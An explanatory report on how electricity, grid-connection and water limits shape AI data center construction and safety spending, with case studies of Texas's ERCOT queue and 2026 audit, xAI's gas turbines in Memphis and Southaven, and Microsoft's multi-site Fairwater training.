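# How Energy and Water Limits Could Shape AI Development and Safety Practices

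## How power and water limit computing

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large collection of numbers, and running one means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times for each word of an answer. This happens in data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Training is the process of building a model, and inference is running the finished model, for users or for tests. Both require compute, the computers' processing capacity. Compute requires electricity, cooling and, at most sites, a grid operator's permission to connect. In many places at least one of these has become scarce, and the shortage may affect which models developers build, where they run them and how much they spend on checking that the models are safe.

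### From the power plant to the answer

Transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances at high voltage, which reduces the current needed and so the energy lost as heat. Near the data center, transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and the site's own connection carries the power the rest of the way. Before approving that connection, the grid operator studies whether the surrounding network can safely carry the new load and what upgrades it would need. Projects waiting for this approval form the interconnection queue. Developers who cannot wait may turn to on-site generation, using power plants, turbines or batteries at the data center to supply it directly.

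Most of the power that enters an AI data center goes to accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that specialize in AI calculations. These chips sit in racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a rack of the chip designer Nvidia's 2020 generation drew about 13 kilowatts, a rack of its Blackwell generation draws 130, and a rack of its Rubin generation is to draw 600, the peak demand of about 65 households. The chips in a rack also compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange data, which makes power demand fluctuate. Demand at AI data centers has swung by tens of megawatts, around half of their rated capacity, in less than a second, which is one reason operators now install large batteries.

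Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove that heat also use electricity. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The IEA puts the best large sites at 1.1 to 1.2 and older ones at 1.5 to 1.7. A site's PUE is largely fixed once it is built, because its location and cooling system are hard to change.

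### Energy, capacity and delivery

Complaints that AI is "running out of power" can refer to three separate quantities. One is the energy used over a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the world's electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), where one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. Data centers used about 485 TWh, or 1.7%. That small share does not suggest that the world lacks the energy to run them.

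Capacity is the power that plants can supply at a given moment. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every instant, so the grid needs enough capacity for the hour of highest demand. A data center that runs day and night adds its full load to that hour. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build everything they propose, in Britain or in Texas, where requests exceed the state's record peak several times over. But even a fraction of these projects would force a grid operator to find new plants or arrange curtailment, which is a temporary cut in a customer's use, ordered or agreed, when the grid is short of power. A few hours of curtailment a year can take the place of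 a new power plant and barely change the total energy used that year.

Computing is also limited by delivery, the ability to bring power to a particular site. A data center cannot use surplus electricity from a distant region if the lines between them are full. AI data centers could in principle be built far from other electricity users, but most are not. When the IEA mapped 21 very large ones in the United States, it found 19 within 65 km of the center of a city of at least 100,000 people, where the network was already heavily loaded.

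Grids run short of peak capacity and delivery before they run short of energy, because expanding capacity and delivery requires construction. A grid can often produce more energy over a year by running existing plants for more hours. Meeting a higher peak requires new plants or storage, and supplying a new site requires lines and substations, which have to wait for permits and parts. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarizes the IEA's latest outlook, in which developers build a data center in two or three years, while a high-voltage line or a substation takes roughly twice as long. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) gives a wider gap, with one to three years for a data center and five to 15 for grid infrastructure. In 2025 the IEA estimated, from a location-by-location analysis, that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data center capacity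 planned worldwide by 2030.

How soon a data center can get electricity matters much more than the price of that electricity. By the IEA's figures, cutting-edge AI data centers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including their computers, so a 100-megawatt site costs $4 billion to $5 billion. Running that site at full power for a year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $70 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer will therefore pay a good deal extra to get power a year sooner.

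### Cooling and water

Data centers use water mainly to remove heat, and the amount depends on the cooling method. Air cooling blows outside air, or air cooled by chillers, past the machines. It needs little or no water, but the fans and chillers draw more electricity, especially on hot days, when many grids are close to their own peak. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity but more water, which absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat per liter as it evaporates. A site that shed 100 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would lose about 150,000 liters an hour, or 3.6 million liters a day.

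Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid past the chips. Liquids carry far more heat than air, and the densest racks increasingly require them. The loop itself loses hardly any water, but the heat still has to leave the building. The site's water use depends largely on how that happens, which a developer's promise of a "closed loop" doesn't specify. Dry radiators with fans consume almost no water, while a site with an evaporative tower can consume as much as any other evaporatively cooled site.

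Water withdrawal and water consumption are easy to confuse. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. In a cooling tower, evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. The drained water counts as withdrawal, but it does not count as consumption if it returns to the source through a treatment plant. A town with small pipes may worry most about withdrawal on the hottest day, while a town with a shrinking aquifer may worry most about consumption over the year.

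Power plants use water too. Coal plants, nuclear plants and many gas plants drive turbines with steam and need cooling to condense it. Some pass huge volumes of river or sea water through once and return nearly all of it, warmer. Others recirculate water through cooling towers, withdrawing much less but evaporating more. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water. A data center that switches from evaporative to dry cooling uses less local water but more electricity, so a power plant elsewhere may consume more water and offset part of the water saving. Where the grid connection caps the site's power, the higher PUE also leaves less for computing.

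### How fast demand is growing, and what holds it back

Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA, and AI-focused data centers used about 50% more, while total world use grew by 3%. In April 2026, the agency projected that data centers' electricity use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and that AI-focused data centers' use would more than triple to about 465 TWh. By November, the projection for all data centers had risen slightly to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which, Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, includes policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force.

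These projections already account for limits on supply, so they do not show how much computing people would buy without those limits. The IEA bases its model on expected server shipments, and its central case allows for equipment shortages and grid delays. Although investment had boomed, the IEA kept its 2030 projection close to the one it made in 2025 because it judged that bottlenecks made faster growth unlikely in the near term. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides from June (Kauf, 2026), lists six of these bottlenecks. The table gives the IEA's lead times and O'Sullivan's lead time for transmission lines.

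| Bottleneck | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines | About 5 years for delivery |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years on average |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many jurisdictions |
| New transmission lines | Roughly twice the 2 to 3 years of a data center |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 years for a new factory; shortage until at least late 2027 |
| Advanced chip packaging | A limit on chip supply in 2025; still on the list in June 2026 |

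A developer can wait for equipment and a grid connection at the same time, so the longest wait determines when a site can start operating. Transformers ordered on the first day arrive at about the time the building is ready. A grid connection or a gas turbine may come years later, so individual sites often have to wait for power.

Memory supply may be just as tight across the industry. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Analysts cited by the IEA think that current memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the pace in the agency's central case. When growth is close to two limits, slow growth alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible. A company that says it has too little compute may lack electricity, chips, or the money for either.

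### Safety overhead

Safety overhead is the extra compute, power, hardware or time that goes into making an AI system safer or checking that it is safe.

Some safety work is one-off. Before a release, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers also do interpretability studies, which explain a model's behavior through its internal calculations. The computing this work requires does not grow with the number of users. If tests use 1 gigawatt-hour and the model then uses 100 in service, testing adds 1%. For a model with a tenth of the traffic, the same tests add 10%. Tests also tend to need all their machines at once, in the weeks before a launch.

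Other safeguards run on every request. A misuse classifier, which is a smaller model or detector, screens requests and answers for dangerous content. A monitor may read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These safeguards use computing power for as long as the model is in service, and they use more as traffic rises.

Redundancy requires keeping extra equipment ready, such as backup power, spare machines or a second site. Its main purpose is reliability, but it also serves safety to the extent that monitors and shutdown systems depend on machines that stay on. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to run reliably. A 100-megawatt load would therefore need 130 to 170 megawatts of capacity, at a time when turbines take five years to arrive.

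For a site whose power is capped, a simple formula ties these quantities together:

work served = site power / (PUE × energy per unit of work × (1 + safety overhead))

Safety overhead is measured here as a fraction of the energy used for the work itself. A site with 100 megawatts, a PUE of 1.25 and no safety overhead has 80 megawatts for its computers (100 divided by 1.25), or 80 million watt-hours each hour. The number of answers it can produce with that energy depends enormously on the kind of answer. The IEA gives indicative figures for one mid-sized open model: 0.05 watt-hours for a short text, 7.6 when the model reasons first, and about 50 when it reasons through a multi-step task as an agent. In an hour, the site could then serve 1.6 billion short texts, 10.5 million reasoned answers or 1.6 million agent tasks. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the IEA's figures count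 the GPUs' electricity alone and come from standardized tests, and a commercial service may use less energy per answer.

An overhead of 10% would reduce each of those counts by about 9%. The overhead of a real safeguard has to be measured, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done for its own misuse filters. Backup generators cost money and require permits, but they do not enter the formula while idle because they take none of the site's power.

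The terms also change at very different speeds. Getting more power to a site can take five years or longer. Improving PUE usually requires a new building, though going from 1.6 to 1.2 would yield a third more computing from the same connection. Energy per unit of work falls much faster because better software needs no construction. The IEA cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. A company can reduce its safety overhead in an afternoon by skipping a test or switching off a monitor. It gains little by doing so while machines are idle, but once the site is full, every watt-hour used for safety work displaces a customer's request or an experiment.

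Two questions follow. Do limits on power and water favor some model designs, some ways of running AI and some places over others? And when computing is scarce, do companies cut safety evaluations, safeguards, backup capacity and interpretability research first? The formula shows only that they could. Whether they do depends on how much each cut would drive away customers or lead to legal trouble or accidents. A documented case is evidence only to the extent that it shows what was scarce and what the company gave up.

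## Texas: the connection queue and the 2026 pause

### The blackout of February 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells across Texas while households turned up their heating. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and more than 200 people died.

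In a joint report that November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids, found that frozen equipment had disabled the most generating units and that fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, came second. The blackouts caused some of the fuel problems, because gas wells, compressors and processing plants need electricity. Utilities that rotate blackouts spare the circuits of customers registered as critical, such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed had never registered, so utilities cut them off. Power plants then received less gas and produced less electricity, which worsened the shortage. The cold reduced gas output more than the power cuts did, so registration alone would not have prevented the disaster. Later in 2021, Texas lawmakers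 ordered state agencies to identify and map the critical gas facilities.

Utilities cut power to gas compressors because the compressors were not on their lists of loads to protect, not because anyone had judged them less important than houses. A data center also has support functions that a plan could omit, such as the servers that run a misuse classifier or store the logs that a monitor reads. An operator who must shed load quickly will probably protect whatever is in the plan, and the plan is likely to put paying customers first. Unlike the loss of gas, which reduced the electricity supply within hours, the loss of a classifier does no harm if the model it screens shuts down at the same time. The danger arises when the two run on different machines and only the model stays on.

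### Senate Bill 6

By 2025, data centers asking to connect were straining the grid. That June, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, which covers new or expanded sites with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT (2026) equates 75 megawatts with the demand of 18,750 homes at peak hours. The Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower the threshold.

Developers of such a site first pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the land. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one, and describe their backup generators. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that ERCOT can use the generator information to see what it can call on in an emergency. Finally, developers contribute to the cost of the connection and post financial security. According to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s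 Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, the security for the current round of projects is $50,000 per megawatt, which comes to $5 million for a 100-megawatt site.

Once connected, a large site can lose power on ERCOT's orders. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can tell large sites, with reasonable notice, to start their backup generators or reduce their use. It must first use most of the other available market services. If the shortage persists and rolling blackouts begin, utilities can disconnect large sites that joined the grid after 2025. Those sites must install the disconnection equipment before they connect. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities, including gas compressors like those that lost power in the 2021 blackouts. ERCOT can also pay large users that volunteer to cut demand at a day's notice.

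A separate rule applies to data centers that locate beside an existing power plant and take its output. Vegas (2026) told state legislators in *ERCOT Update* that this arrangement must not stop ERCOT from using the plant to supply other customers in an emergency. The rule covers only plants that existed before September 2025, so it does not apply to developers who build new ones.

### From the June directive to the December audit

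Until 2026, ERCOT studied each connection request separately. Each large new project changed the flows on the surrounding network and could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it in the queue, which engineers then had to redo. On June 18, the commission approved a new process in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects together and divides the network's available capacity among them. In the first round, called Batch Zero, projects that ERCOT classifies as "base load" keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied loads" may get all, some or none of the capacity they requested for each year from 2028 to 2032. All other projects wait for the next round, which opens in the summer of 2027.

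On June 10, Abbott had already directed the commission to make data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure that serves them and to ensure that connecting them lowers household bills. In July the regulators replied with a list of measures, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). One would make new data centers quickly reduce their power use when ERCOT instructs them to. The regulators also asked for a law requiring data centers to register with the state, to give it accurate figures on their electricity and water use.

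Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that only 17% of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey on water use, although ignoring it can be a misdemeanor.

Demand on the grid reached a record 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium*. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process and barred any from moving forward until the audit was complete. Connection requests before ERCOT total more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centers, according to the announcement, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project must report its expected annual and peak electricity use, its progress in building or buying its own generation, its expected water use and water source,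 and its cooling technology. The audit also covers tax breaks, effects on neighbors and ownership.

ERCOT responded the same day by withholding the Batch Zero classifications due on August 7 and ceasing to approve the final switch-on of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In slides for the commission's August 20 meeting, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 sites that had completed every other step and could otherwise have started by the end of the year. Together they plan to draw 6,608 megawatts at their peak within five years. The order did not stop construction, so Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) argues that it is not a moratorium on development, unlike the construction bans some other places have adopted.

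The order changed the timing of the checks more than their content. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT's general counsel testified to the commission that ERCOT had always planned to verify developers' claims. It had meant to do so while the study went on. Abbott was running for reelection, and in a June poll 56% of Texans opposed data centers in their own communities. The 17 finished sites, at least, had already passed the studies that test whether the network can carry them and were waiting for the state's permission.

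On August 20 the commission let ERCOT move its deadlines and keep processing projects during the audit. ERCOT planned to give projects conditional classifications by August 31, and it did not ask to postpone the study's results, due on April 9, 2027. In September, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) described the next step, a questionnaire on community impact that also went to sites too small for Batch Zero. ERCOT scheduled its two reports, on eligibility and community impact, for December 10, and the commission is to consider them on December 17. As of December 7 the findings had not been released, according to Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026). On that schedule, more than four months will have passed without any large data center receiving approval to switch on.

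### Why the queue overstates demand

A queue of 474 gigawatts does not mean that Texas will need 474 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's figures for April 2026, when the total stood at 445.8 gigawatts:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | 22 | 5% |
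| Approved, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Some of the 321 gigawatts may just have been requested early, but developers also have reasons to request power they may never use. A company that wants one 500-megawatt site can apply in three places and build wherever the connection comes first. The queue then includes 1,500 megawatts, 1,000 of which the company won't use. Other applicants plan to sell their land rather than run a data center on it, and land is worth far more with a grid connection. Morrison Foerster describes working on land sales in Texas in which the seller receives a further payment once ERCOT approves the project.

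Under the old system, each speculative request could force a new study of someone else's project. Speculative requests also distort the forecasts that help determine which power lines get built, so households may end up paying for lines to data centers that never open. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT's forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and that ERCOT itself called them wrong.

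Batch Zero has already thinned the queue. Vegas told legislators that by late July, 326 projects with about 205 gigawatts of demand were eligible, while 362 projects with about 294 gigawatts were not, most of them because they had no qualifying study. Officials consider 65 of the eligible gigawatts the most likely to be built by 2032, Webb reports. The queue therefore overstates likely demand several times over, but even 65 gigawatts would add about 70% to the record peak, far more than Texas has ever had to connect in so short a time.

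### Which projects the rules favor

Data centers already in operation gain the most. The pause does not restrict them, and each month without new connections makes their capacity scarcer and more valuable. The base loads gain the next most, because their earlier studies reserve capacity for them. Webb reports that Batch Zero projects could take most of the power available on the grid until 2032, and that later projects may wait years for new lines. Those lines are in doubt because, just before the pause, two leading Republicans in the state senate asked the commission to reject $33 billion worth of them.

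Money also helps developers, more in getting through the delay than in paying the deposit. By the IEA's cost figures, a 100-megawatt AI site costs $4 billion to $5 billion, so a $5 million deposit is about a tenth of 1% of the investment and will hardly affect a company that intends to build. A land speculator with ten such applications has to find $50 million, and the deposit is presumably meant to deter such applicants. Delay is harder on small developers. A lawyer told Webb that they could not afford to keep their financing in place through an audit, and that one client had already asked whether it was too late to get the deposit back. An investor in the same article expected large projects to withstand the delay. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and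 cost projects up to $15 billion. Spread evenly, that is about $300 per kilowatt, less than 1% of what a cutting-edge AI data center costs, so the largest AI companies can absorb it.

Technical skill also limits which projects can connect. Developers must submit computer models showing how their sites will behave on the grid, and when ERCOT reviewed 290 of these models, about 18% were acceptable at first. The models matter because a data center's backup equipment, which protects the computers, may disconnect the whole site when the voltage dips. In June ERCOT found that four groups of large users could drop more than 3.2 gigawatts of demand in a single disturbance, enough to upset the balance of the grid. Backup equipment that protects a site can therefore destabilize the grid unless engineers design it with both in mind.

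The pause favors smaller sites because it does not apply below 75 megawatts. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 megawatts waiting to connect, averaging 56 megawatts each. At a PUE of 1.25, a 74-megawatt site could power about 450 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. That is enough to serve a model to users but too little for the largest training runs, which need hundreds of megawatts in one place. The threshold could shift new construction in Texas toward inference. This is a prediction based on the rules, and developers may well prefer to wait for one large connection.

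Projects that generate their own power have a separate pathway for connecting to the grid. ERCOT subtracts a site's on-site generation from the transmission capacity it needs, so a developer can connect a larger data center through the same lines. This mainly benefits companies that have already ordered turbines, because new orders take five years to arrive. Morrison Foerster asks whether the August order applies to projects that rely entirely on their own plants. If it does not, the pause gives developers a reason not to connect to the grid at all.

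So far, developers get no such advantage for saving water. ERCOT can disqualify a Batch Zero project if its developer gives false information or fails to respond, but the governor's order sets no limit on water use. A developer could truthfully choose "closed-loop" from the order's list of cooling systems and still plan to evaporate millions of liters a day.

The other new pathway is for sites that accept curtailment, which means ERCOT can automatically reduce their power use whenever nearby lines are overloaded. In return, they can use part of the grid before all the new lines are built. This could let them connect years sooner, which for most AI companies would be worth many hours of reduced power. Training can be paused and resumed from saved progress, but users would notice at once if a conversation were interrupted. Pre-release evaluations and interpretability studies can also wait,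 so they are likely candidates for a pause unless a launch depends on them. ERCOT specifies only how many megawatts to cut, and the operator decides which jobs to cut first. The governor's questions don't cover what the computers will run, so Texas could not give safety work the protection it now gives gas compressors.

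## Memphis and Wisconsin: building around a slow grid

A developer who cannot wait for a large grid connection can generate electricity on site or split the computing among several sites that each have some power available. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to generate electricity at its site in Memphis, Tennessee. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train one model together.

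### Colossus

In June 2024 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, announced that it would build a supercomputer called Colossus in a Memphis factory building. In early September, Fortune (2024) quoted a post in which Musk wrote that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were online, 122 days after work began. A newsletter, *The Factory That Changed Everything*, dates the start to the purchase of the building in December 2023. Even the nine months from that date would be fast, since a data center usually takes one to three years to build.

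The grid could not keep up with that pace. According to the newsletter, the building had an 8-megawatt connection, and in July 2024 the city's utility agreed to raise it to 50 megawatts and later to 150. xAI built the substation itself in 97 days for $24 million. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplies the region's power, approved the 150 megawatts in November 2024 but did not approve another 150 until February 2026. An H100 needs well over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need at least twice the 50 megawatts planned as the first step.

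Gas turbines supplied the rest of the power. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that xAI also agreed to curtailment, and Tom's Hardware describes 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries as backup for outages and periods of high demand. Batteries can power a site through an interruption, but they need another source of electricity to charge them.

The turbines had no air permits. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from lawyers for the NAACP, counts 35 of them. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 permanent turbines. In *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center criticized the decision for ignoring the others. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit 6–1 that December, the Tri-State Defender reports. By then the unpermitted turbines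 had supplied power for about a year, and Colossus, whose computing xAI has since leased to Anthropic, was running on the permitted turbines and TVA power.

### Across the state line

xAI bought a building for a second data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis in March 2025. This time it put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border, where SemiAnalysis reports that it had acquired a former Duke Energy power plant. On July 25 the company told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it would run temporary turbines there until it had a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later the regulator replied that these turbines needed no permit if they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months.

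The first turbines arrived on August 1. More followed, and xAI did not notify the state in advance, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The table combines counts from Rozier, Earthjustice, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 (about 350 to 400 megawatts) |
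| February 2026 | 27 (at least 495 megawatts) |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

SemiAnalysis estimates that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. At the time, the turbines at Southaven could supply about half a gigawatt, so either the site had another large source of power or it was not yet drawing a gigawatt.

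xAI also started some of the turbines with weaker pollution controls than others. In November 2025 its consultant told the regulator that the smaller turbines had catalytic equipment, which removes most of the smog-forming nitrogen oxides, while the larger ones relied on water injection. The company says that local air quality still meets federal standards, the Memphis Flyer reports.

In March 2026 the state permitted 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The NAACP and two other groups appealed. Supply problems then delayed the permanent turbines, and on July 30 the regulator let xAI keep 13 of the 69 temporary turbines past their 12-month limit, three of them for up to five extra months. Most of the 69 must stop by April 2027, and the last by July 14.

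### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, arguing that the federal Clean Air Act required permits before the turbines were installed. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data center a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's advice to xAI does not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law.

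The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. UNB's *Justice Department moves to dismiss pollution lawsuit against Musk’s xAI data center* puts the cost of the data center at $20 billion. If its equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for a year would waste about $4 billion, so even the maximum penalty might cost less than waiting. The NAACP also wants the court to order the turbines switched off. That would be a bigger threat, but it would come too late if the case lasts beyond next July.

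xAI therefore gained time by running turbines before the usual review of their pollution, and the neighbors bore the risk. This is a documented case of a company putting speed ahead of an environmental check. It is not evidence about how thoroughly xAI tests Grok.

### Training one model in two places

Microsoft's Atlanta data center began operating in October 2025. It is the second with the company's Fairwater design, after one in Wisconsin, and GeekWire puts the two roughly 700 miles apart. Building them side by side would have made the engineering easier, but Microsoft explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work across sites.

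During training, each chip processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, should change. The chips then combine their results and all apply the same update before starting the next slice, so if one result is late, every other chip waits.

Distance adds latency, the time a signal takes to arrive. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles. That delay is too long for chips that share the work on a single slice, because they exchange data many times per update, so engineers keep them in one building. Two sites that work on separate slices need to exchange results only once per update, so bandwidth, the amount of data the link carries each second, matters much more than a few milliseconds of latency.

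A model with a trillion parameters, sending two bytes of data for each, would exchange 16 trillion bits per update. If the chips calculate for 10 seconds and then wait for the exchange, a link of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds and leave them idle 94% of the time. A link a hundred times faster would take 1.6 seconds and leave them idle 14% of the time. Engineers can reduce the wait further by sending some results while the chips are still calculating. Microsoft has relied mainly on faster links, deploying 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, which increased its network's total mileage by more than a quarter in a year.

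The alternative is to synchronize less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each group of chips a full copy of the model, trained the copies separately for hundreds of steps, then averaged the changes and continued from the result. If the two sites in the example synchronized every 500 steps, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then exchange data for 160, so they would be idle only 3% of the time even with the slow link. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the averaged model worse, especially with many sites. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but its models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents.

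Frontier developers have already trained models across several data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, synchronizing at every step, and OpenAI described training GPT-4.5 across several data centers too. Neither company gave the distances between its sites. Microsoft says Fairwater can do this between distant states, but did not name a model trained that way in its announcement. There is good evidence that a company with its own fast network can combine sites, but much less that a frontier model can be trained with infrequent synchronization over ordinary links.

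Microsoft writes in *Infinite scale* (2025) that Atlanta's grid is reliable enough for it to omit on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, which saves money and lets the site open sooner. The company is aiming for 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Training can tolerate such outages. A site without backup would suit a safety monitor less well if the model it screened ran in another state, because the model could keep running while the monitor was down, though nothing suggests that Microsoft has such an arrangement.

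### Rules that look for large sites

Some rules identify large training runs by the size of the site. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 in a number format common in training, so Colossus was almost exactly at the threshold when it opened with 100,000 of them. Newer chips reach it with less power. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs about 1.8 × 10^17 operations a second and draws about 140 kilowatts at Fairwater, so 556 racks drawing 78 megawatts would reach the threshold.

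A developer with a gigawatt of these racks would have to divide them among 13 sites to keep each below the threshold. The Fairwater sites are far too large to avoid such a rule, and a company would be unlikely to build 13 small sites just to avoid filing a report. Scarce power is a better reason to build small sites, as is the Texas pause, which exempts them. Methods like DiLoCo could make these sites useful for training as well as inference.

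The executive order also covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, and the European Union's AI Act uses a similar test with a threshold of 10^25. Spreading a run across sites does not change its total but makes it harder for an outsider to check. At Southaven, the NAACP's lawyers counted turbines in aerial and satellite photographs and used thermal images to show that at least nine of 18 were running. Photographs of 13 ordinary data centers would not reveal that they were training the same model, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's records or inspect the network traffic between the sites.

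### The case that money will overcome the limit

A 1-gigawatt site running at full power for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, the site costs $40 billion to $50 billion. Spread over five years, that is $8 billion to $10 billion a year, so electricity adds only 5% to 7%. If the equipment lasts eight years, electricity adds 8% to 11%. Doubling the price of power would raise a developer's total costs by less than a tenth in most of these cases.

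The research group Epoch AI built on this point in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025). It argued that power is unlikely to stop the growth of AI in the United States, because companies can afford more expensive sources, such as on-site gas and solar panels with batteries, and because data centers can free up room on the grid by using less power at peak hours.

A large data center's budget can cover solar power and batteries. In a sunny place where panels average 20% of their rated output, supplying one gigawatt around the clock takes 5 gigawatts of panels and perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At assumed installed costs of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total would be $8.6 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the data center. The site would still need gas or grid power during long cloudy spells. But a turbine shortage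 does not rule out solar power, because panels and batteries are made in different factories.

History also offers some support for this view. Demand for electricity from American utilities grew little for about 25 years, and Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says in Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, that the utilities "got out of practice" at building. If so, the recent pace of construction is a poor guide to what they could do with enough customers and money. Colossus is the most vivid evidence, since xAI had the chips running before TVA had approved the full connection.

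### Why the delay still matters

Money can buy power quickly only when equipment is available, and gas turbines have a five-year backlog. A company can outbid a rival for an earlier place in the manufacturer's queue, but the rival then waits longer, and the industry gets no more turbines overall until factories expand. Even xAI, which had the money and the permit, had to keep its trailers at Southaven because the permanent turbines were late. Its fast start also depended on a regulator's interpretation of the law that a federal judge has since rejected, so other developers may hesitate to rely on it.

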